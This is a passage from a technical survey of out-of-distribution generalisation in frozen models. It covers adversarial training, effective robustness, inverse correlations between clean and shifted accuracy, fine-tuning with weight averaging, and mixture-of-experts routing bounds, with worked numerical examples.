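When the spurious feature is small, an attack can easily overwhelm it, so adversarial training teaches the model to disregard it. This nearly doubles the loss in the training environment but cuts the loss in the new one by about two thirds. When the spurious feature is large, adversarial training makes the model rely on it more, and the loss in the new environment rises by about a third. In the earlier example of animal photographs, the small feature is like a faint noise pattern from one camera, and the large one is like a green meadow.

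A developer therefore needs to know which features are likely to change before using adversarial training to protect against distribution shift. Attack tests on images from the training environment cannot identify these features. In the example with the large spurious feature, ℓ∞ training lowers the adversarial loss in the training environment, and nothing there reveals the problem.

Adversarial training can also help when the task rewards insensitivity to small details. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that adversarially trained CLIP encoders were significantly better than ordinary ones at predicting which of two images people would judge more similar to a third. This was true even on clean images and without any training on the similarity data.

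This does not mean that robust classifiers categorise objects as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier in the disagreeing pairs matched people's choices about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because each choice matched exactly one classifier in the pair. A better test used 17 robust classifiers that had played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

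## How clean accuracy and shifted accuracy move together or apart

Adversarially trained networks are often less accurate than ordinary ones on shifted images, but they are also less accurate on clean images, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from the shift. The same problem arises whenever two frozen models differ in clean accuracy. To address it, researchers test many models on both an ordinary test set and a shifted one, and estimate the shifted accuracy that usually goes with a given clean accuracy.

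### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted each model as a point, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical one. They then fitted a line to the models that had no special training for robustness. A model's height above this line is its effective robustness:

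$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - b\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Here $b$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. The line is straight only after the accuracies are rescaled, usually to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Suppose a shift halves those odds for every ordinary model. A model with 80% clean accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or 67% accuracy. A model with 90% clean accuracy falls to 82%. If another model scores 80% on clean data and 70% on shifted data, its effective robustness is about 3 points, since the line predicts 67%.

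A model can have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate under shift than the model it was made from. For example, modifying a model with 90% clean accuracy could lower its shifted accuracy from 82% to 70%. Taori and colleagues call this change in shifted accuracy relative robustness, and they expect a useful method to improve both measures. Adversarial training often improves only effective robustness. On sets of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points.

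The drop in accuracy alone can be even more misleading, because a model that is already inaccurate has less accuracy to lose. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict where road users will move. When the test scenes had unusually many irrelevant road users, the performance of a naive predictor that ignored the map and all other traffic fell less than that of a model called Wayformer. But the naive predictor's best guess of the final position was off by 12.8 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for Wayformer.

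### The rising line

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. For ImageNetV2, a new test set that imitates the original, the line relating clean accuracy to shifted accuracy explained practically all the variation in shifted accuracy among ordinary models. It explained 95% for ObjectNet and 83% for one set of video frames. Most methods meant to improve robustness had little effect on natural shifts, even if they helped against artificial noise or blur. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. The most notable models gained 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points, and one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

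In 2021, Miller and others found a similar pattern across many datasets and named it "accuracy on the line". They used a slightly different rescaling, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. If the line holds, a developer can improve shifted accuracy by improving clean accuracy.

Mania and Sra offer an explanation for why a model with higher clean accuracy keeps its lead on shifted data. It assumes that the same kinds of example occur about as often in both test sets, and that a more accurate model rarely fails on an example that a less accurate one gets right. The explanation is of little use for severe shifts, where the first assumption fails.

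The choice of test images can also make the relationship between clean and shifted accuracy nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only images that one particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower clean accuracy than this network scored near chance on ImageNet-A, while among better models, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose steeply with clean accuracy.

### How a rising line can hide a trade-off

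Clean and shifted accuracy can conflict even when they fall on a rising line. Suppose three networks recognise an animal from its shape with 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy in every environment. The background indicates the right animal 95% of the time in training but only 50% of the time in a new region. Each network also has a variant that follows the background on a random fifth of the pictures.

| Accuracy from shape | Shape only: clean / shifted | With background: clean / shifted |
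|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% / 70% | 75% / 66% |
| 80% | 80% / 80% | 83% / 74% |
| 90% | 90% / 90% | 91% / 82% |

Using the background raises clean accuracy and lowers shifted accuracy in every row. Yet the correlation between the two accuracies across all six models is +0.83, because the models differ more in how well they recognise shapes than in how much they use backgrounds. A study that pooled these models could therefore miss the trade-off.

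### Inverse correlations in real data

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies missed trade-offs between clean and shifted accuracy. Their main example is Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images in which a network must detect tumours at a hospital it has not seen. They took ten pretrained networks that differed only in their random starting point, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data (epochs), with ten random seeds each.

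In nearly all ten networks, longer training raised clean accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. Clean accuracy varied little, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty that pushed each layer to rely on different features from the others. The resulting models covered a much wider range of clean accuracy. In some networks, the two accuracies first rose together, and then shifted accuracy fell as clean accuracy kept rising.

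Teney and colleagues then showed how an analysis could miss the trade-off. They replotted the ordinary models, using only those trained for ten epochs and putting all ten networks on one graph. The points formed a vertical line, with similar clean accuracy and widely varying shifted accuracy, as in a large earlier study by Wenzel and others that reported no trade-off. Fixing the number of epochs had removed the variation that revealed the inverse pattern, and differences between the networks hid what was left.

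Keeping only the models with the highest clean accuracy has a similar effect, because it discards any model with lower clean accuracy but better shifted accuracy.

Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations between clean and shifted accuracy in four of five further datasets. One contained abstracts of scientific papers from different periods, and another was Waterbirds, where the link between bird and background reverses in the test data. The researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate how common such cases are. They suggest that the two accuracies usually rise together under mild shifts and move in opposite directions under stronger ones, while every model does badly under the most severe shifts. This ordering is informal because they did not measure the shifts on a common scale.

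### Memorised label errors

Wrong labels in the training data can also make the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. With correct labels, networks with higher clean accuracy also tended to have higher shifted accuracy. When the researchers corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained until the networks fitted every training label, the correlation became negative. It was weaker but still positive among networks that had not fitted all the wrong labels, for instance because training stopped early.

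To fit a wrong label, a network has to use details that distinguish that one image from similar ones. Each detail has little effect on ordinary test images, but a shift that changes many of them together can do serious damage. Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier. In a simplified version, the classifier gives a weight $v$ to each of $k$ irrelevant features. The shift moves each feature independently, by an average of $a$ against the correct answer and with a spread of $\sigma$. If an input originally had a score of at most $s$ in favour of the correct answer, and $s \le kva$, then

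$$P(\text{error after the shift}) \;\ge\; 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,\big(a - \frac{s}{kv}\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $v = 0.1$, $a = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $s = 2$, the guaranteed error probability is 22% for 50 irrelevant features and 99% for 100. More training data can therefore reduce shifted accuracy, because a larger dataset with the same rate of label errors contains more errors to memorise. In the researchers' simulation with noisy labels, clean accuracy rose with the amount of data while shifted accuracy fell. The theorem requires the shift to push predictions away from the correct answer, so it doesn't apply to a shift whose effects on the irrelevant features cancel out.

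### Do the benchmarks test the right thing?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a test set can reveal reliance on spurious features. They show that clean and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive linear relationship when these conditions hold. According to a related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the spurious correlations must reverse in the shifted data or become much weaker relative to the noise. Most popular benchmarks show the linear relationship, so Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues conclude that those benchmarks are unsuitable for testing methods that remove spurious features. They recommend looking for data from natural interventions such as a pandemic.

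This criticism of the benchmarks is convincing, but it does not show that deployed models will encounter the harmful shifts that the benchmarks lack. If a background remains a good clue at every hospital or in every region where a model is deployed, relying on it does no harm.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched existing shifted test sets for subsets on which models with higher clean accuracy did worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly, and used an optimisation program to select the subsets. On wildlife pictures from a new camera location, the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy was +0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 pictures. The selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats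 and infrared shots, while the excluded ones showed bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was +0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images.

The table lists the largest subset in each dataset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Shifted test data | Examples in the subset | Share of the test data |
|---|---|---|
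| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from another photo collection (VLCS) | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 250 | 6% |

A search for negative correlations may find some by chance, so the researchers used one group of models to choose the examples and another to measure the correlation. The negative correlation also held for chest X-rays when the two groups had different architectures. The correlation stayed positive on randomly chosen subsets and was near zero on the examples that models misclassified most often.

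These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not prove that spurious features are the cause. Mislabelled test images could produce the same pattern, because a good model would be marked wrong for giving the true answer. Labelling errors alone are unlikely to account for 77% of the X-rays, but hospitals may also differ in what they record as a finding. If they do, the problem would be a conflict between environments, which removing spurious features would not solve.

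Researchers broadly agree that shifted accuracy often rises with clean accuracy on standard benchmarks, and that there are exceptions. They disagree about how much weight to give average accuracy. On one view, which Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues mention and reject, a correlation is not spurious if it still helps on the shifted data as a whole. The disagreement largely disappears once the evaluator specifies which environments matter. If the images of partly hidden animals and the infrared images count as a separate environment, worst-environment risk will reflect a failure that is hard to see in average accuracy.

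Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best training methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. They advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

### What fine-tuning does to pretrained features

Many frozen models are large pretrained networks that a developer has fine-tuned for a particular task. Fine-tuning can damage features that the network does not use on the task data. Sanyal and colleagues cite a proof by Kumar and others that fine-tuning can create a trade-off between clean and shifted accuracy in two-layer linear networks.

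For example, suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$. The first layer computes $h = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and the last layer outputs $vh$. The pretrained weights are $b_1 = 1$, $b_2 = 1.25$ and $v = 0.8$, so the network computes $0.8x_1 + x_2$. The coefficient on $x_1$ is slightly too small, while the coefficient on $x_2$ is correct.

In the fine-tuning data, $x_2$ is always zero. Training in small steps corrects the response to $x_1$ by raising $b_1$ to 1.09 and $v$ to 0.91. Nothing in the data affects $b_2$, so it stays the same, but the larger $v$ also increases the response to $x_2$. The tuned network computes $x_1 + 1.14x_2$, which fits the fine-tuning data perfectly but gives $x_2$ too much weight in a new environment.

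One remedy is to average the weights of the original and tuned networks:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

The next table gives the squared errors in this example, with $\alpha = 0.5$. In the new environment, $x_1$ has a variance of 1 and $x_2$ a variance of 4.

| Network | Error on data like the fine-tuning data | Error in the new environment |
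|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Fine-tuned | 0 | 0.082 |
| Average of the two | 0.011 | 0.031 |

Averaging the two networks keeps most of the improvement on the familiar data and does better than either network in the new environment, where they make opposite errors. This is a lucky feature of the example and is not guaranteed in a deep network, where averaging the weights could also produce a poor model.

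### How effective robustness changes during training

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2022) measured pretrained image classifiers after every epoch of fine-tuning. Effective robustness generally rose to a peak, then gradually disappeared, although a little remained at the end on some datasets. Networks trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness. The peak was higher when the pretraining dataset was larger, more varied and more difficult.

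At their peak, the pretrained networks correctly classified about 10% of the examples that every ordinary model got wrong. This violates the second condition in Mania and Sra's explanation of the line, which helps explain how the pretrained networks rose above the line. Fine-tuning apparently makes them more like ordinary models.

As their effective robustness fell, these networks' shifted accuracy kept rising, but more slowly than expected from the line, given their growing clean accuracy. Stopping training when effective robustness peaked would have given a developer a network with higher effective robustness but lower accuracy, even on the shifted data. In the Camelyon17 experiments, by contrast, shifted accuracy fell, so stopping earlier would have helped. A developer needs some shifted data to tell these situations apart.

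Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep effective robustness high at high clean accuracy, and none worked. They report that later work by Wortsman and others succeeded with weight averaging. CLIP has high effective robustness before fine-tuning, and averaging its original and fine-tuned weights can improve both clean and shifted accuracy. The result is a single frozen network, so it takes no more compute to run than either the original or the fine-tuned network. At the time, the method worked only for models like CLIP, which can already do the task before fine-tuning.

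Large pretrained models can also have these problems. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) adapted CLIP to unfamiliar tasks. They found that it could reach excellent clean accuracy, but that even a mild shift of a type rare in its pretraining data could hurt it more than it hurt networks trained from scratch. Further training on that shift made CLIP considerably more robust.

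Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models without any task-specific training. On the subsets where other networks' clean and shifted accuracy were negatively correlated, these models' accuracies were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against taking this as a sign of robustness, because the models had not been trained specifically on either test set. Both sets may have been equally unfamiliar to the models, or both may have been in the pretraining data.

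### Winning under mild shift and losing under strong shift

Most benchmarks test only one strength of each shift. Li, Hong and colleagues instead added ten levels of noise to images of handwritten digits and trained networks on clean and very slightly noisy images. Their training methods included Mixup and CAD, which are meant to improve accuracy in new environments. For each method, they picked the three models that did best at noise level 4 and tested them at higher levels.

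| Network and training method | Noise level 4 | Noise level 5 | Noise level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |

Among the small networks, CAD was slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4, though the difference was within the variation between models. At level 6, CAD was more than 10 points behind. The ranking also depended on the architecture, since Mixup was far better than ordinary training for the small network but far worse for the ResNet-50.

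Images of which parts of the input influenced the networks suggest a reason for such reversals. A network with ordinary training relied on small local details, which are highly predictive until noise destroys them, while one trained with CAD relied more on the digit's overall shape. A high score at one shift strength may therefore mean only that the shift was too weak to destroy the features the model uses. Training on strongly shifted data protected the model against all milder shifts in some tasks, but in others it helped little or even reduced accuracy under them.

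### Useful features before the last layer

Many studies evaluate a pretrained network by retraining only its last layer and freezing the rest, as Teney and colleagues did for Camelyon17 and Moayeri and colleagues did for Waterbirds. A poor result may reflect the features that reach the last layer rather than everything the network has learned.

In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained a linear classifier on the output of each earlier layer and compared the best of these with a retrained last layer. When both were trained on plenty of labelled shifted data, the earlier layer was more accurate by 1.6 to 16.8 points in ResNets, but the difference was only −0.2 to +1.3 points in vision transformers. Earlier layers often did better even when the classifiers were trained only on unshifted data, with a gain of about 20 points on a dataset of celebrity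 faces.

One reason may be that the final layers compress images of the same class into tight clusters, which discards details that would be useful elsewhere. But Uselis and Oh used labelled shifted data to choose the best layer, even in the experiments that did not train on any. A developer who must freeze the model before seeing the new environment would have to guess which layer is best and might gain less.

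### What a correlation says about a limit

A linear trend between clean and shifted accuracy can exist without a limit such as the conflict floor, and vice versa, because the trend describes the sampled models and the limit applies to every fixed function.

In the earlier example, two hospitals label 10% of the same scans differently, with two possible labels. Suppose a series of models learns hospital A's rule with increasing accuracy, and each model has the same error rate on disputed and undisputed scans. Models that are 80%, 90% and 100% accurate at A are then 74%, 82% and 90% accurate at B. These points lie on a straight rising line, so improving clean accuracy also improves accuracy at B, but the conflict floor of 5% remains.

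An inverse correlation is equally weak evidence that clean and shifted accuracy cannot improve together. Teney and colleagues found one among the networks they trained on Camelyon17, but they note that the best published methods, which build in extra knowledge about the task, beat both the highest clean accuracy and the highest shifted accuracy of those networks.

If a new model resembles those in the sample and the shift is similar, the line relating clean to shifted accuracy gives a reasonable estimate of the new model's shifted accuracy. The line is less useful for judging whether a particular change to a network would help. To learn that, a developer has to compare versions of the same network that differ only in, for example, the number of training epochs or the use of weight averaging.

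## What routing can fix: more mechanisms and better selection

A mixture of experts lets a frozen network use a different expert for each environment, whereas a static rule must use one compromise for all of them. This helps only if some expert suits the environment and the router picks it. Guo and colleagues express these two conditions as a bound on worst-environment risk.

### Coverage and selection error

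Suppose that a model has experts $f_1,\dots,f_K$ and that its router sends each input to exactly one of them. Let $k^*(e)$ be the expert with the lowest average loss in environment $e$. Coverage is the worst-environment risk that the model would have if it always used this expert:

$$\beta_{\text{cov}} = \sup_e \min_k\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_e}\big[\ell(f_k(x),y)\big]$$

The selection error $\delta(e)$ is the share of inputs in environment $e$ that the router sends to the wrong expert, so lower values are better.

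Now assume that the loss always lies between 0 and some maximum $L_{\max}$, and take a single input from environment $e$. If the router picks $k^*(e)$, the model's loss is that expert's loss. Otherwise the loss is at most $L_{\max}$. In both cases,

$$\ell(f(x),y) \;\le\; \ell\big(f_{k^*(e)}(x),y\big) + L_{\max}\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the router picks another expert}]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Averaged over the environment, the first term on the right is at most $\beta_{\text{cov}}$ and the second is $L_{\max}\,\delta(e)$. Taking the worst environment gives the bound:

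$$R_{\text{env}} \;\le\; \beta_{\text{cov}} + L_{\max}\,\sup_e \delta(e)$$

Suppose the maximum loss is 1, coverage is 0.10 and the largest selection error is 0.15. The model's worst-environment risk is then at most 0.25. This is below the floor of 0.30 that a stability limit of 0.4 imposed on a static rule in the earlier example. If the selection error is 0.25 instead, the bound is 0.35, and the developer can no longer tell from it whether the routed model is better than the static one.

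### Why the bound is loose

The bound assigns the maximum loss to every misrouted input, even if the expert that receives it still gives the right answer. Suppose coverage is 0.10, selection error is 0.25, and the experts that receive the misrouted inputs are wrong on only 30% of them. The model's error rate is then at most 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.175, half the bound of 0.35.

The definition of selection error can also penalise a good router. Suppose one expert is always right on daytime photographs and always wrong on night ones, and a second expert is the reverse. In an environment with equal numbers of day and night photographs, each expert has an error rate of 0.5, so coverage is 0.5. A router that sends every photograph to the expert that gets it right makes no mistakes, but it sends half the inputs away from whichever expert counts as the best one, so its selection error is 0.5 and the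 bound is 1.

The proof also assumes that the router picks a single expert, but Guo and colleagues' model averages its experts. A similar bound holds for a model that averages the experts' final outputs if the loss is convex, meaning that the loss of an averaged prediction never exceeds the average of the losses. The average weight on experts other than the best one then replaces the selection error. If the best expert receives 85% of the weight on average, the second term is again $0.15\,L_{\max}$. This bound does not cover Guo and colleagues' model either, because that model mixes its experts inside the network and then processes the result further.

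### What routing does to the stability floor

The comparison between 0.25 and 0.30 leaves out the stability of the experts. In the earlier example, the loss in the shifted environment was at least $0.6 - 0.75\eta$, and the stability limit capped the reliance weight $\eta$ at 0.4. For simplicity, we treat this lower bound as the actual loss. If every expert belongs to the same family and obeys the same cap, the best expert in that environment has a loss of 0.30, so coverage can't be lower than 0.30. A coverage of 0.10 needs an expert with a reliance weight of about 0.67.

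A routed model can include such an expert because stability risk is an average over ordinary data. Suppose the router uses a weight of 0.3 on 80% of ordinary inputs and 0.67 on the rest. The average weight is about 0.37, which meets the limit as long as perturbations don't change the router's choices. In the shifted environment, most inputs should go to the expert with weight 0.67, so the guaranteed limit on output change there is 0.67 instead of 0.4. The model becomes more accurate in that environment by being less stable there. A developer who requires every input to meet the stability limit can't make this trade.

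Routing can help without exceeding the cap when environments need different weights. For the earlier pair of environments, with losses of $0.6 - 0.75\eta$ and $0.1 + 0.8\eta$, the best single weight gives a loss of about 0.36 in both. Two experts with weights of 0.4 and 0 have losses of 0.30 and 0.10 in their own environments, so coverage is 0.30, and neither expert exceeds the cap. Guo and colleagues' contrast between knowledge graphs and citation graphs is an example.

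### How much the input must reveal

Better coverage helps little if the router can't distinguish the environments. A simple argument, which is not part of Guo and colleagues' theorem, shows how well any router can perform.

Suppose that environment A needs expert $a$ and environment B needs a different expert $b$. Let $S$ be the set of inputs that the router sends to $a$, and let $P_A(S)$ and $P_B(S)$ be the shares of each environment's inputs that fall in this set. In A, the selection error is $1 - P_A(S)$. In B, it is at least $P_B(S)$, because every input in $S$ goes to the wrong expert. Adding the two gives

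$$\delta(A) + \delta(B) \;\ge\; 1 - \big[P_A(S) - P_B(S)\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \text{TV}(P_A, P_B)$$

Here $\text{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no inputs.

For example, suppose that 80% of the scans at hospital A and 10% of those at hospital B carry a certain scanner's mark, and that the scans do not otherwise differ. The total variation distance between the two hospitals' scans is then 0.7. A router that sends marked scans to A's expert and the others to B's sends 20% of A's scans and 10% of B's to the wrong expert. These error rates add up to 30%, which is the minimum for that distance.

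The larger of the two errors is at least half their sum. The table shows the resulting bound when coverage is 0.10 and the maximum loss is 1.

| Total variation distance | Larger selection error is at least | Best guarantee the bound could give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

Routing is guaranteed to bring the risk below the static floor of 0.30 only if the environments are more than 0.6 apart. It is therefore most promising when the input shows which environment it came from.

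The overlap limit applies to the router's choice of expert, which does not always affect the answer. The quantity $1 - \text{TV}$ equals the sum of $\min\{p_A(x), p_B(x)\}$ over all inputs. The conflict floor uses the same sum but includes only inputs for which the correct answers differ. If two hospitals share many scans and agree on how to label them, a router will often pick the "wrong" expert for a shared scan, but both experts can still label it correctly.

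The argument also assumes a router designed with full knowledge of both environments. A real router learns from its training environments. Inputs from a third environment may differ enough from both to be easy to separate in principle, but the training data doesn't show which expert should handle them.

### A routed graph network with frozen weights

Guo and colleagues built STEM-GNN, a two-layer graph network whose last layer has three experts, to put these ideas into practice. A router with about 2,300 parameters combines the experts separately for each node, using soft routing. For stability, the model also replaces each node's representation with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook and uses the penalty on the final layer's weights.

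The researchers pretrained the network, fine-tuned it on clean graphs, and selected the version with the best accuracy on clean validation data. They then tested it without updating it further.

On eight clean benchmarks, STEM-GNN had an average accuracy of 80.79%, compared with 79.26% for GFT, the best pretrained network with a static rule. STEM-GNN came first on all eight, though on PubMed, a network of medical papers, it led by only 0.14 points and both models had standard deviations above 1. The experts contributed less to the average than the penalty or the codebook did. Removing the experts lowered it by 0.78 points, to 80.01%, which is still above GFT's average. Removing the penalty lowered it by 1.17 points, and removing the codebook lowered it by 1.57.

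To create distribution shift, the researchers sorted the nodes of each graph by their number of links or by their similarity to their neighbours. They used the lowest 15% and the highest 15% as two test buckets and drew the training nodes from the rest. Three datasets and two kinds of shift gave six comparisons with five other methods. STEM-GNN was the most accurate in the high bucket in all six, but in the low bucket in only one. The low bucket was harder for STEM-GNN every time, so its advantage was mostly in the easier bucket.

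### The best average without the best worst case

The main experiment tested all three demands on a frozen model at once. The researchers sorted nodes by similarity to their neighbours, trained on nodes from the middle of the range and tested on three buckets from the least similar 30%. They also tested ordinary nodes after randomly masking 20% to 80% of the features. Cora is another citation network, and WikiCS links Wikipedia articles. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

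| | Cora | PubMed | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM-GNN, clean | 87.31 | 90.14 | 85.57 |
| STEM-GNN, masked features | 85.88 | 86.26 | 83.90 |
| STEM-GNN, worst bucket | 78.45 | 84.77 | 79.02 |
| Best worst bucket of any other method | 79.11 (GraphMETRO) | 85.88 (CaNet) | 80.84 (TFEGNN) |
| STEM-GNN, average of the three measures | 83.88 | 87.06 | 82.83 |
| Best average of any other method | 82.40 (GFT) | 86.80 (CaNet) | 82.32 (TFEGNN) |

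STEM-GNN has the best three-way average on every dataset, but on each one another method has a better worst-bucket score. On Cora, STEM-GNN trails by 0.66 points, which is within the variation between runs. On PubMed and WikiCS, it trails by 1.11 and 1.82 points, which are more than twice the larger standard deviation. Guo and colleagues describe the result as a better balance, which is accurate if a developer cares equally about the three measures. A developer who wants the lowest worst-environment risk would choose a different method on each dataset.

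These results don't count against routing in general, because on two of the three datasets the method with the best worst-bucket result also used routing. Guo and colleagues class both of these methods, GraphMETRO and CaNet, as routing by the input.

### What the experts contributed

Removing only the experts from STEM-GNN gives a more direct measure of their value. The table shows the accuracy in the worst bucket and its standard deviation.

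| Dataset | With experts | Without experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 78.45 ± 0.77 | 77.76 ± 1.66 | 0.69 |
| PubMed | 84.77 ± 0.50 | 84.14 ± 0.35 | 0.63 |
| WikiCS | 79.02 ± 0.67 | 77.43 ± 0.54 | 1.59 |

The difference is smaller than the standard deviations on Cora, slightly larger than them on PubMed and more than twice as large on WikiCS. These deviations measure the spread of single runs, and an average over ten runs varies less. If the runs were independent, the difference is about 1.2 standard errors on Cora, 3 on PubMed and 6 on WikiCS. The experts therefore probably helped on PubMed and almost certainly helped on WikiCS, but the Cora result could be chance.

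Averaged over the three datasets, removing the experts lowered the score on the worst bucket by 0.97 points, hardly more than removing the codebook (0.95) or the penalty (0.81), although Guo and colleagues see the experts as the main reason for the model's wider coverage. Some of the experts' benefit could also come from size. All three experts run on every input, and STEM-GNN has 9.9 million parameters, compared with GFT's 7.6 million. The researchers do not report enlarging the version without experts to the size of the full model.

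On WikiCS, the router's weights varied with how similar a node was to its neighbours. The first expert had the largest weight for 62% of the nodes least like their neighbours and 46% of those most like them. For the third expert, these figures were 25% and 43%. The router therefore uses its input, but it is far from assigning one expert to each environment.

These shares can be used to calculate what the bound would guarantee. Suppose the two groups of nodes need different experts and the router's choice is the expert with the largest weight. In the most favourable case, the first expert is best for the first group and the third expert is best for the second, so the selection errors are 38% and 57%. The bound then allows a worst-case error rate above 57%, although the model's measured error rate in the worst WikiCS bucket was only 21%. The buckets are not exactly the same as the groups, but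 the gap is large enough to suggest that the bound doesn't explain the model's accuracy. Either the groups do not need different experts, or averaging the experts makes the choice between them much less important.

### Making a wrong choice less costly

The second term of the bound is the selection error multiplied by the maximum loss. A developer can therefore also reduce risk by training experts that do reasonably well on inputs meant for another expert.

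Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, take this approach. Their starting point is GroupDRO, which trains one classifier to minimise the loss in its worst training environment. Their method, MEDRO, shares most of the network but gives each of $m$ training environments its own final layer, or head. If $R_{ij}$ is the loss of head $i$ on environment $j$, training minimises

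$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_{ii} + \mu \max_{i,j} R_{ij}$$

The first term trains each head to perform well in its own environment. The second penalises the worst of all $m^2$ pairings of heads and environments, and the constant $\mu$ sets the weight of this penalty. With three hospitals, there are nine pairings, including hospital A's head on hospital B's scans.

The second term alone can't improve on GroupDRO. Each head is a single classifier, so its worst loss can't be lower than that of the best single classifier with the same features, and identical heads can reach that minimum. Any advantage must come from differences between the heads and from how the model combines them. Jeong and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by adding a penalty that made the heads more similar. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.9%, close to GroupDRO's 84.1%.

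The environment is unknown at test time, so the model either averages the heads equally or uses a small router, which the researchers call a gate. They compared both with other methods on eight image and text datasets.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, average of eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.6% |
| GroupDRO, one head | 67.4% |
| GroupDRO, several heads with different random starts | 67.8% |
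| MEDRO, equal average | 69.5% |
| MEDRO, learned gate | 70.0% |

GroupDRO with several heads has the same architecture as MEDRO and also averages its heads, so extra heads alone account for only 0.4 points of the gain. The training objective added 1.7 points. The learned gate added only another 0.5 and made no difference on three of the eight datasets. The strongest competing method, LISA, reached 69.3%, so MEDRO's lead over it is also small.

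The improvement came with lower average accuracy. In a separate comparison on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, MEDRO raised worst-group accuracy from GroupDRO's 85.7% to 89.4% but lowered average accuracy from 93.7% to 92.2%. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 96.1% to 94.2%.

These tests mostly change the proportions of groups the model has already seen. Results are less consistent in environments new to the model. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, MEDRO scored 87.8% at the unseen hospital, while GroupDRO scored 68.4% and ordinary training with pretrained weights scored 84.2%. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, MEDRO and ordinary training scored practically the same (31.5% and 31.0%) on a measure that weights all species equally.

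### Ignoring the learned router

MEDRO's gate performed slightly better than an equal average. In other cases, the learned router hurts performance because it learned which expert was best on the training data, and the environment has since changed.

Honda, Oka and colleagues, in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, studied this in language tasks where models take shortcuts, such as concluding that one sentence follows from another because they share many words. They added 10 or 15 experts to the last layer of BERT, a pretrained language model, and used a training penalty to encourage the router to send different inputs to different experts. They hoped the experts would then rely on different clues.

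After training, they kept the experts but replaced the router's weights with one of two fixed rules. The first weights all experts equally. The second, pessimistic rule scores each label by the lowest probability any expert gives it, then chooses the label with the highest score. Suppose three experts give "paraphrase" probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05. The equal average is 0.55, so the model answers "paraphrase". Under the pessimistic rule, "paraphrase" scores 0.05 and "not a paraphrase" scores 0.2, so the model answers "not a paraphrase".

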